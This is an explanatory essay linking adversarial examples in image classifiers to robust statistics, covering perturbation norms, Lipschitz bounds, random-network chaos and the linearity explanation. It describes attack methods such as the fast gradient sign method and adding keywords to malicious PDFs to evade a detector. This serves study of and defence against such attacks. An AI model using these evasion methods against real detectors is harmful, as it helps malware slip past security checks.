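# Why deep networks are vulnerable to small input perturbations, and what robust statistics has to do with it

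## What are adversarial examples, and what is robust statistics?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model that was right about the original is wrong about the changed version. The best-known examples are photographs. A neural network labels a picture correctly but labels a slightly changed copy an ostrich, though a person can see no difference between the two. *Neural Networks* (2022), lecture notes for a statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University, lists other examples in text classification, speech recognition, and programs that play games or control robots.

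Robust statistics is an older subject. Since the 1960s, statisticians have studied how an estimate, such as an average or a fitted line, changes when some of the data are wrong, and they have designed estimates that change little.

Adversarial examples and robust statistics both involve small disturbances with large effects, but the two subjects mean different things by "disturbance" and "sensitive". One argument for using robust statistics to explain adversarial examples is roughly that a deep network is a stack of nonlinear regressions, each feeding its output and its errors to the next. Classical regressions are known to be very sensitive to outliers, which are observations that do not follow the pattern of most of the data, so a stack of regressions should be even more sensitive. Whether this argument works depends on what the two terms mean in each subject.

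### Measuring a small change

Take a classifier f, a function that assigns a label to an input x. For a grey image, x is a list of numbers, one per pixel, running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose the correct label is y and the classifier gets it right, so f(x) = y. An adversarial example is an input x + δ for which

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y.

Here δ is the change, one number per pixel, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The definition assumes that no change within the budget alters the true label. If ε is large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into a real 7, classifying the result as a 7 is not a mistake.

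The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a list of changes as a single number. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose one attacker shifts every pixel of a four-pixel image by 0.1, up or down. The l-infinity size is 0.1 and the l2 size is √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. A second attacker shifts only one pixel, by 0.2, so the l-infinity and l2 sizes are both 0.2. An l-infinity budget of 0.1 therefore permits only the first attack, while an l2 budget of 0.2 permits both.

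The gap between the norms grows with the number of pixels. Images in MNIST, a standard test collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 is a change of l-infinity size 0.1 and l2 size √784 × 0.1 = 2.8. To compare changes across images of different sizes, some papers divide the l2 size by the square root of the number of pixels. The result is the root-mean-square (RMS) change, a measure of the typical change per pixel.

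### The discovery in 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They tested an assumption that most people in the field would have shared, that if a network classifies an image correctly, it will also classify correctly anything very close to that image. They picked an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r, in the l2 norm, such that the network gives x + r the label l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1.

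Solving that problem exactly is hard, so they approximated it. They minimised the size of the change times a weight c, plus the network's loss on the label l (a number that falls as the network becomes more confident in l). They then searched for a value of c that gave the image the wrong label with little distortion. The procedure uses the network's derivatives, rather than chance, to choose how to change the image.

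"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports finding adversarial examples for every image and network tested. The networks ranged from small digit classifiers to AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier at the time, and a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, or less than two steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

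The digit experiments compared deliberate distortion with random noise. Deliberate distortion with an RMS of 0.063 reduced the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, left digits that a person can hardly read, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 had almost no effect. Two such networks made no errors on noisy training images, and in a separate test on fresh images, three similar networks misclassified fewer than 3%.

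So the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Random noise doesn't have the same effect, which rules out the idea that the network has learned only a small region around each training image and guesses at random outside it. If that were true, the Carnegie Mellon University notes point out, random noise would push an image out of its region just as well. Szegedy and colleagues suggested instead that adversarial examples sit in pockets so improbable that ordinary test images almost never land in one, yet so densely scattered that there is one near almost every image. This describes the puzzle more than it solves it. They also examined how much each layer can amplify a disturbance, which is where the stacking argument begins.

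They also found that adversarial images often transfer, meaning that images built to fool one network also fool another. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half, trained networks on each half, and tested the adversarial images made for one network on the others. The results were more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. At the smallest distortion that fooled the original network, a network of the same shape trained on the other half erred on only 5.9% of the images, against 2.4% under random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the distortions to an RMS of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. Two networks with no training images in common are evidently vulnerable to some of the same distortions, but an attacker who doesn't have the target network needs larger distortions.

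Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked finished classifiers before Szegedy and colleagues did, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first came out in 2013. They used simpler models and had a more practical concern, malware. They cite earlier attacks on linear classifiers. Their method changes the input step by step to lower the score that the classifier computes before it decides, stopping when the change reaches the allowed limit. On digits, it made a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, mistake a "3" for a "7".

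The more realistic test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each represented only by its keyword counts. Removing content from a PDF tends to break it, so the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to get malicious files past the linear classifier almost every time. An attacker who had never seen the classifier and trained a substitute on 100 files did only slightly worse.

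Neural networks with one hidden layer looked much safer at first, because their scores are nearly flat far from the decision boundary and an attack that follows the slope stops there. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the malicious file towards known harmless ones, the attack made progress again. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, and this applies to most of the defences that people have proposed since.

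The two 2013 papers differ in what they count as a small change. An altered PDF can look different as long as it still works as malware, and the attacker can change only a limited number of keywords. Imperceptibility matters for photographs because it guarantees that the true label hasn't changed.

### A network as layered regression

The stacking argument needs a network to be a stack of regressions, and in a fairly literal sense it is one. Start with logistic regression, the standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score s, and then squashes the score into the range from 0 to 1:

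s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … , p = eˢ / (1 + eˢ).

We can build a neural network with one hidden layer by running several logistic regressions on the same inputs, each with its own weights, and using their outputs as the inputs to one more logistic regression. Suppose an image has two pixels with brightness 0.6 and 0.4. The first regression, or hidden unit, has weights 4 and −4, so its score is 0.8 and its output is 0.69. A second hidden unit has weights −4 and 4, so its score is −0.8 and its output is 0.31. The final regression takes only these two outputs as inputs. With weights 5 and −5, it computes a score of 1.9 and a probability of 0.87.

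Each additional row of regressions inserted before the last one makes the network deeper. Many networks replace the squashing function with a simpler one that sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones alone, but the construction is the same. *A Statistical View of Deep Learning (I)* (2015) describes these layered regressions as recursive generalised linear models, after the family of methods that includes logistic regression.

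The analogy fails in one respect, which is that nobody has observed the "correct" output of a hidden unit, whereas an ordinary regression is fitted to observed outcomes. The training data contain only inputs and final labels, and training sets the weights of the hidden regressions to make the final output match the labels. So it isn't obvious what it would mean for a hidden layer to make an error and pass it on, except that its output changes when its input changes.

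The 2013 data also give a reason to be careful about attributing this vulnerability to depth. Szegedy and colleagues included digit classifiers with no hidden layer, which amount to a single logistic regression extended to ten classes. The least regularised of these needed an average distortion of 0.062 before its accuracy fell to zero, about the same as the two networks with two hidden layers, which needed 0.058 and 0.065.

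### Fitting a function and using it

Write the whole network as φ(x; w), where x is the input and w stands for all the weights in all the layers. Training, or fitting, means choosing w to make the average loss on the training data small:

(1/n) Σ loss(yᵢ, φ(xᵢ; w)).

The usual training method applies the chain rule backwards through the layers to compute how the loss changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After training, the weights w stay fixed, and the network is a function that takes a new input x and returns an answer.

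Training adjusts the weights while the data stays fixed, whereas an attacker builds an adversarial example by adjusting the input while the weights stay fixed. The mathematics is nearly identical, since both apply the chain rule to the same φ, and this is probably one reason people confuse the two. But how much the output changes when x changes is a separate question from how much w changes when the training data changes, and a model can be robust to one kind of change but not the other.

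### Outliers, contamination and the breakdown point

Robust statistics studies how much a few bad data points can change an estimate. The sample 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 has a mean of 3 and a median, or middle value, of 3. If somebody mistypes the last number as 500, the mean jumps to 102, which is far from all five values, while the median is still 3.

A typing error of that size is easy to spot, but errors nobody would spot can also do harm. John Tukey made this observation in a 1960 survey, and it got the field going. *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973) gives the numbers. Tukey mixed data from a standard normal distribution with a small share from a normal distribution three times as wide. With a 10% share, the efficiency of the mean drops to about 70%, meaning it does about as well as the best available estimate would with 30% of the data thrown away. The median does better than the mean at that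 share. A trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme 6% of values at each end before averaging, keeps more than about 95% efficiency from no contamination to 10%.

Contamination affects estimates of spread even more. Statisticians had long preferred the standard deviation to the average absolute deviation because it is more accurate on perfectly normal data. In Tukey's mixture, contaminating just 0.18% of the observations is enough to make the average absolute deviation more accurate. Real data usually contain much more contamination than that. Hampel collected reports from industry, medicine and seismology and concluded that 5 to 10% wrong values "seem to be the rule rather than the exception".

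Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, writes that Tukey was apparently the first to recognise this extreme sensitivity as the underlying problem. Peter Huber had supplied much of the theory in 1964. His contamination model supposes that each observation comes from the assumed distribution with probability 1 − η and from a completely unknown one with probability η. (Statisticians often write ε for this share; η distinguishes it from the perturbation budget.) The mean minimises the sum of squared errors, so an observation's influence on it grows in proportion to its distance. Huber's estimator instead minimises a sum that squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so an observation's influence stops growing beyond a certain distance.

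Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, describes a stronger version of contamination, in which an adversary looks at the finished sample and replaces a fraction η of it with any values. Swapping 5 for 500 is a case of this with η = 1/5. The median still works well against this adversary. For normal data with variance 1 and η below a third, its error is, with high probability, at most of the order of 1/√n + η. The first term comes from having only n observations and the second from the contamination. The problem is harder when each observation is a long list of numbers, as an image is. According to Kamath, every method known before 2016 either took time that grew exponentially with the length of the list or made errors that grew with it.

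The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of bad observations that can move it arbitrarily far. For the mean of n values it is 1/n, since one bad value is always enough. For the median, Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n, which is 3/5 for five values. Replacing two of the numbers 1 to 5 can raise the median to 5 at most, because three original values remain and the median must lie within their range. Replacing three can move it arbitrarily far.

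The breakdown point only describes when an estimate fails completely. The influence function complements it by measuring how much adding a tiny amount of data at one point changes an estimate. Huber thought that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point near 50% was just as foolish as uncritically using a method with one below 5%.

### Before the fit and after it

All of this concerns bad data used in fitting a model, whereas an adversarial example is an input to a model that has already been fitted. Biggio and colleagues assumed an attacker who can alter test inputs but not the training data. Security researchers have separate names for the two kinds of attack. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of such attacks, uses "evasion" for manipulating the input to a trained classifier and "poisoning" for tampering with the training.

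*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a sensible defence depends on whether the data are damaged before or after the model is fitted. In robust statistics the damage comes first, so the statistician can be somewhat optimistic and look for a clean data set that might lie behind the damaged one and that a model fits well. When the damage comes after the model is finished, the natural strategy is pessimistic, which means picking the model whose worst case is least bad. Adversarial examples call for the pessimistic strategy, while the classical tools of robust statistics follow the optimistic one.

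Two small models illustrate the difference. The first always predicts 3, the mean of its training values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A single bad training value can ruin this model, but no perturbation of its input changes its prediction. The second is a line fitted, with the most outlier-resistant method available, to data that really do rise by 1,000 for every unit of x. A few wild observations barely change the slope, but a change of 0.01 in the input still moves the prediction by 10.

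## Does stacking nonlinear regressions make a model fragile?

A regression with a slope of 1,000 turns a tiny change in its input into a large change in its prediction. According to the stacking argument, a deep network can produce the same effect with many regressions in a row, each with a much smaller slope. The "error" each layer passes to the next is the change in its output caused by a change in its input, with all the weights held fixed.

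### The case for amplification

Call the input z₀ = x, and let layer k compute zₖ = φₖ(zₖ₋₁). For a small enough change δ, each layer acts on the change almost exactly as a matrix would. This matrix is the layer's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each of its outputs changes with each of its inputs. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a network with K layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians,

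J = J_K … J₂ J₁,

and the output changes by about Jδ. Suppose every layer makes the change 1.5 times longer. After two layers it is 2.25 times as long, after ten layers about 58 times, and after twenty about 3,300 times. No single layer looks especially sensitive, but the growth is exponential in the number of layers. If every layer instead multiplied the change by 0.9, ten layers would shrink it to about a third. So the argument depends on a factual claim, that the layers of real networks mostly enlarge the changes that matter.

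Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, call this growth the "error amplification effect" and measured it in Inception v3, a photograph classifier. They ran an original image x and a changed image x′ through the network and compared the outputs f_l of each layer l:

E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖.

The changed images were adversarial images that a second network, a denoiser, had partly cleaned. Averaged over 30 images, the small change that remained grew from layer to layer. At the top of the network, it was close in size to the change caused by the uncleaned adversarial images and far larger than the change caused by random noise. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) also reports that the disturbance gradually grows through a network, but adds that it is hard to measure in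 a way that allows comparisons between models.

This is decent evidence that amplification happens, but weaker evidence that depth causes the vulnerability. An attacker chooses a change because it produces a wrong answer, so the top layer was bound to look very different. E_l is also a relative measure, so it rises if a layer removes most of the original signal and leaves the disturbance unchanged.

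In Liao and colleagues' comparison, the same layers amplified a small error but not a larger one, which also complicates the idea that stacking layers makes a model fragile. They trained another denoiser to match the network's top-layer outputs rather than the original pixels. Its images had more pixel error than the adversarial images, yet they changed the top-layer outputs about as much as random noise did. On the larger of two attacks built against Inception v3, accuracy was 69.2% with this denoiser and 13.8% with the one trained on pixels.

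### An upper limit on the gain

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change that it allows, anywhere. For two layers with constants L₁ and L₂,

‖φ₂(φ₁(x + δ)) − φ₂(φ₁(x))‖ ≤ L₂ ‖φ₁(x + δ) − φ₁(x)‖ ≤ L₂ L₁ ‖δ‖.

Repeating the step for each further layer gives L ≤ L₁ L₂ … L_K.

Each factor is easy to bound. Take a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds constants b, and sets negative results to zero (the last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU). The constants cancel when we subtract one output from another, and setting negative numbers to zero never moves two numbers further apart. So the layer can't stretch a change by more than W does. The most that W can stretch any vector is its spectral norm ‖W‖, and therefore

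L ≤ ‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖ … ‖W_K‖.

The 2013 paper on adversarial examples by Szegedy and colleagues derived this bound, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still gives it in the same form. The 2013 paper computed a value for each layer of AlexNet. The five convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, had values of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11. The three fully connected layers had values of 3.12, 4 and 4. The product of all eight values is about 790,000.

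Even that is too low to be a true upper limit. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, never enlarges a change. Avant and Morgansen (2021) show in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* that it can when the windows overlap, because a change to a value that is the largest in several windows is copied into each one's output. AlexNet's windows are three units wide and move two units at a time, so one value can belong to four windows, and max pooling can double the length of a change. AlexNet has three such steps, which raises the limit eightfold, to about 6.3 million.

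The Lipschitz constant matters because it gives a guarantee. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score f(x), and let the margin be m = |f(x)|. If ‖δ‖ < m/L, then

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖ < m,

which is too small a change to bring the score to zero. So there is no adversarial example within distance m/L of x. With more than two classes, let g be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. The cheapest way to close it is to lower one score by g/2 and raise the other by g/2, a change of length g/√2, so the guaranteed radius is g/(√2 L).

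We can check the guarantee on the two-pixel network from earlier. Its hidden units have weights (4, −4) and (−4, 4), which form a matrix with spectral norm 8. The squashing function has a slope of at most 1/4, and the final weights (5, −5) have length 7.07, so the bound on L is 8 × 1/4 × 7.07 = 14.1. The image (0.6, 0.4) had a score of 1.9, so its guaranteed radius is 1.9/14.1 = 0.134. The guarantee is almost exact in this case, since the decision changes where the two pixels are equal, and the nearest such image, (0.5, 0.5), is 0.141 away.

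This guarantee is useless for AlexNet. With the lower figure of 790,000, a gap of 10 between the top two scores guarantees that the prediction stays the same only within a radius of about 0.000009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the usual 256 brightness levels, changing one pixel by one level moves the input more than 400 times that far.

A small L rules out nearby adversarial examples, but a large upper bound on L doesn't show that any exist, as Szegedy and colleagues warned. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) is mainly about rounding errors, which arise in every layer and pass through all the later ones. It mistakenly takes the product of norms as an indication that deeper layers make disturbances grow. The product is only an upper bound on that growth, and it can rise steeply with depth while the actual growth hardly changes.

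### How far the limit lies from the truth

Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Their matrices are diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2). Each has norm 2, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of 4. But the two layers together return every input unchanged, so the true gain is 1.

The bound is exact only when the change each layer stretches most comes out in the direction that the next layer stretches most. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) calculates the effect of misalignment in an extreme case, where each layer stretches one direction far more than any other and these directions are random. Each activation step between two wide layers then lowers the attainable gain by a factor of about π, so with five weight matrices and four activation steps between them, the bound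 is too high by a factor of about 97. Real layers stretch many directions almost equally, so the reduction is usually smaller.

Scaman and Virmaux also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. With only two inputs, however, a computer can search a fine grid of input points for the steepest one. They trained networks of four depths, with 20 units per layer, on 15,000 points from one smooth random function:

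| Layers | Product bound | Constant found by grid search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 |

This is the most direct test of the stacking argument, and the results count against it. From four to ten layers, the bound rises about 580-fold while the measured constant rises 2.6-fold, and the seven-layer network is slightly less sensitive than the four-layer one. This is probably because all four networks were learning the same function. A network that fits a function well must have roughly the same slope as that function, however many layers it has.

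Their digit classifiers seem to fit the argument a little better. From four layers to ten, the bound rose from 174 to 4.5 million, and the largest gain found by a randomised search rose from 25.5 to 107.8. The search can miss steeper points, so these gains are lower limits. Still, this suggests that depth did add sensitivity, perhaps by a factor of four over six extra layers. If the growth is exponential, that is a factor of about 1.27 per added layer, but two small experiments can't settle whether it is.

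For larger networks, researchers can only estimate upper and lower limits on the Lipschitz constant. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) uses the product of the layer constants as the upper limit and the largest Jacobian norm at any training input as the lower one. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer photograph classifier, the two limits were about 40 orders of magnitude apart after training. The upper limit was already around 10²⁷ before training. A vision transformer has no finite upper limit, because its attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so their slope keeps rising as the inputs get larger.

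The true value is probably much nearer the lower limit. Khromov and Singh trained a small classifier on points in a square and checked its gain at a million locations. The lower limit was 135.8, the upper limit was 389.1, and the largest gain they found was 144.2. For ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, they blended the 1,000 training images with the largest Jacobian norms into a million new images, and the norms rose by less than a factor of two. Blends of photographs cover very little of the space of possible images, so this isn't proof, but a hidden factor of 10⁴⁰ seems very unlikely.

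The statistician Cosma Shalizi raised a more basic objection in slides from 2014 that he later posted as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. He found the Lipschitz constant unpersuasive as an explanation because it is a global property, not a local one. A function can be extremely steep in some region far from any photograph and almost flat around every photograph. Its Lipschitz constant would then be huge, even though no small change to a photograph could fool it.

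I think Shalizi's objection defeats the product bound as an explanation, but not the idea of measuring gain near the data. In Khromov and Singh's small example, the network was steepest along the decision boundary, close to the training points, so the global and local Lipschitz constants were nearly equal. Avant and Morgansen computed guarantees that hold only near a given image. Within a small enough distance of the image, some ReLU units stay at zero under any perturbation, so the calculation can leave them out. This raised the guaranteed radius from 0.00051 to 0.052 for one MNIST digit, and from 0.00039 to 0.0042 for one small colour photograph. These distances are still small. Successful attacks on Szegedy and colleagues' two-hidden-layer digit networks had an average l2 size of about 1.6 to 1.8, though those were different networks.

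### Order and chaos in random networks

Whether layers typically enlarge a change has a precise answer for very wide networks with random weights, which is how training usually starts. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) worked it out in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. Give each layer N units and draw every weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/N. Suppose a small change uⱼ reaches unit j. The activation function multiplies it by its slope at that point, φ′ⱼ. Each unit in the next layer then adds up N such changes with random weights, so the average squared change in one unit is (σ²/N) Σ (φ′ⱼuⱼ)². Adding this up over the N units of the next layer, each layer multiplies the squared length of the change by roughly

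χ = σ² × (the average of φ′²).

After k layers the factor is χᵏ. Nearby inputs converge as they pass through the network if χ is below 1 and separate if it is above 1. Poole and colleagues call these the ordered and chaotic phases. A gain of 1.5 per layer corresponds to χ = 2.25, well inside the chaotic phase.

For tanh, an S-shaped activation function that runs from −1 to 1, and with no added constants, the border between the ordered and chaotic phases lies at σ = 1. In the chaotic phase, two almost identical inputs move apart as they pass through the layers. Because tanh has a limited range, they can't separate forever, and they end up a typical distance apart that doesn't depend on how close they started. In the ordered phase, every input ends up at the same output, so the network is perfectly stable but can't tell inputs apart.

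*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) showed that very deep networks of this kind train successfully only near the border between the two extremes. Far from that border, differences between inputs fade or blow up before they reach the last layer, and so do the derivatives that training sends back. People who build deep networks therefore choose starting weights that keep χ close to 1, to avoid exponential amplification.

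In ReLU networks, the product bound can far exceed the typical growth of a small change. The slope is 1 for about half the units and 0 for the rest, so χ = σ²/2 and the border is at σ² = 2, where a typical small change keeps its length through any number of layers. But the spectral norm of a wide random matrix of this kind is about 2σ, or 2.83, so the bound for ten layers allows growth by a factor of about 33,000.

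This analysis describes a change in a typical direction, but an attacker looks for the worst one, and later theorems show that even random networks have adversarial examples. It also describes only the weights before training. Khromov and Singh trained two fully connected networks, with 256 and 65,536 units per hidden layer, on a simplified version of the digits. During training, the largest Jacobian norm at the training inputs grew 63-fold in the narrower network and 40-fold in the wider one. The number of layers stayed the same, so this increase came from training.

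### Gain means little without the margin

A gain of 58 is a problem in itself for a network that predicts a quantity, such as a price, but for a classifier only the position of the decision boundary matters. Doubling every weight in a ten-layer ReLU network with no added constants doubles the gain of each layer and makes L 1,024 times as large. Every score also becomes 1,024 times as large, so m/L and the decision on every input stay the same.

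*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant L produces a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial examples. Béthune and colleagues also trained networks that can't amplify a change to their input, however many layers they have. In these networks, the weight matrices rotate their inputs without stretching them, and the activation function only sorts pairs of values.

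Béthune and colleagues proved that such 1-Lipschitz networks can separate any two classes that lie a positive distance apart, although people had often assumed the networks were too rigid to be useful. One of their networks learned the outline of a Koch snowflake, a shape with corners at every scale. Another reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after the researchers replaced the labels with random ones. To memorise random labels, a network must place its boundary between images regardless of what they show, and it can do so without amplifying changes to its input. Adversarial examples exist wherever that boundary passes close to an image.

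The constraint is still useful. With L = 1 and two classes, the score |f(x)| is itself a guaranteed radius, so no extra computation is needed. In the ideal case, where f(x) is the signed distance from x to the best possible boundary, the guarantee is exact. Because the network can't raise its scores by steepening its slope, training can also favor boundaries farther from the data. How strongly it does depends on the loss, and pushing for larger radii eventually lowers accuracy. With well-chosen settings, a small 1-Lipschitz network correctly classified 88.2% of validation images on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes.

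Szegedy and colleagues' linear digit classifier was about as easy to fool as their deeper ones, though it has only one layer. This is further evidence that stacking isn't the main cause. Stronger penalties on large weights raised the distortion needed to fool the linear classifier from 0.062 to 0.1 and then 0.14, but test error also rose, from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%. Ian Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's co-authors, later attributed the vulnerability of linear models to many tiny input changes adding up within a single weighted sum.

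Layers that each amplify a perturbation slightly can together amplify it a lot, and the results on digit classifiers suggest that this sometimes happens. But a single layer with large weights can amplify it just as much, and ten layers can amplify it as little as one. The clearest drawback of depth is for the defender, because each added layer tends to widen the gap between how robust a network is and how robust anyone can prove it to be with little computation.

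## How can many tiny changes add up to a wrong answer?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models. They argued that changes too small to see can fool any linear model with enough inputs, so their explanation doesn't depend on stacking layers. Earlier guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

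### The worst change to a weighted sum

Take a linear score with n inputs, s = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and an attacker who may change each input by at most ε. A change δ moves the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. The attacker makes each term as large as possible by raising the input by ε where the weight is positive and lowering it by ε where the weight is negative. Each term then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the total is

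ε (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

The sum of the absolute weights is called the l1 norm of w. No other change of at most ε per input can move the score further, because every term is already at its maximum. If there are n inputs and the average absolute weight is m, the score moves by εmn. For a given m, this grows in proportion to n, while the l-infinity size of the change stays at ε.

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the budget is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. A single input can then move the score by only 0.00004. All of them together move it by

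150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9.

In a logistic regression, that is enough to take the estimated probability from 5% to 95%.

Now suppose the signs of the changes are random. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical movement is the square root of the number of inputs times a single contribution:

√150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 0.015.

The two changes have the same size in both the l-infinity and l2 norms and differ only in their signs, but the aligned one moves the score √150,528 ≈ 388 times as far.

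Whether a score change of 5.9 matters depends on how far apart the classes' scores are. If images of the two classes differed by 0.1 in every input, always in the direction of the weight's sign, their scores would differ by about 150 and the attack would be harmless. So having many inputs isn't enough to make a linear classifier fragile. The weights must also align poorly with the difference between the classes, leaving their scores much closer together than the sum of the absolute weights would allow.

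### From linear models to deep networks

A deep network isn't linear, but close to any given input its output changes almost as a linear function would, with the input gradient in the role of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

δ = ε × sign(input gradient of the loss).

They expected the step to work even at some distance from the input, because people choose network components that behave linearly and so are easier to train. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, and designers tune networks with S-shaped activations to stay mostly in the middle, where the curve is nearly straight.

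The attack worked. The MNIST tests used a budget of 0.25, which is large, but the digits are almost purely black and white and people can still read them after the change. The error rate of a logistic regression that tells 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87% of the altered images at a budget of 0.1.

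If the network's function curved sharply, a single step based on the slope at one point would often fail. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of one digit along the attack direction, a maxout network's scores changed almost linearly, and its answers stayed wrong over a wide range of step sizes. Adversarial examples therefore seem to fill broad regions that an attacker can reach by going far enough in roughly the right direction, rather than the tiny, densely scattered pockets that Szegedy and colleagues suggested.

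Broad regions also make it less surprising that attacks transfer between networks. Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial digits for a deep maxout network and showed them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they agreed on the wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The maxout network and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near a particular point, agreed 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task, though they acknowledged that this doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

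The method's success is good evidence that these networks are nearly linear over the range of the perturbations. It's weaker evidence that linearity causes the vulnerability, since a linear score with a gentle slope and a wide margin can withstand small perturbations.

### Why random noise misses what an attack finds

The square root of the dimension also explains why noise is so much less harmful than an attack. Suppose an image with d inputs lies at distance r from a flat decision boundary. The shortest attack moves the image straight towards the boundary and has length r. A random change of length R is mostly parallel to the boundary and typically moves the image only about R/√d towards or away from it, so it has to be about √d times as long as the attack to cross.

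*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved this for linear classifiers and extended it to curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small enough. It also considered an attacker who can choose the best change only within a random subspace of m dimensions. Such a subspace typically contains a fraction m/d of the squared length of any given direction, so the attacker needs a change √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted one. If m is 1% of d, the change must be ten times as long. An attacker with very little control over the direction of a change can therefore still do much better than noise.

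Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four trained networks, including two ImageNet photograph classifiers, for subspaces ranging from the whole input space down to a hundredth of its dimensions. On average, the measured lengths were within 10% of the prediction. For one ImageNet network, they built a successful attack entirely from faint, overlapping copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The older digit experiments roughly fit the rule too. The digit images have 784 pixels, so √d is 28, and noise sixteen times as large as the attack caused errors on about half the digits.

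Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, looked for an adversarial change to each image. Where they found one, they also tried 2,000 random changes to the same image, each up to a fixed multiple of the adversarial change's length. In the typical two-class problem from CIFAR-10, they found adversarial changes for 90% of test images. At least one of the 2,000 random changes fooled the classifier on 0.2% of those images when the limit was twice the adversarial change's length, 2.6% at five times and 41% at ten times. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the inputs have many more dimensions, the share was 2.5% at ten times.

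The 41% is far higher than a flat boundary would produce. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 inputs, so noise ten times as long as the attack typically covers only 10/55, or 18%, of the distance to a flat boundary. Fewer than one image in 10,000 should have failed at least once in 2,000 tries. The attack probably missed the shortest successful change for many images. Changes about 60% too long would explain the 41%, and a boundary that curves towards the image might too. The flat-boundary model predicts the right direction of the effect, but its estimate of how often noise succeeds can be badly wrong.

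Testing a classifier with random noise is therefore a poor way to measure its resistance to attack. Sutton and colleagues proved that near a flat boundary, the chance that a random change of a given length crosses it falls exponentially with the dimension, so finding even one failure can take an enormous number of tries. Training on noisy images also helps little, because random noise has, on average, no component along the direction an attacker would choose. When Goodfellow and colleagues randomly added or subtracted 0.25 at every pixel during training, the error rate under attack was 86.2%, compared with 89.4% when they trained without noise.

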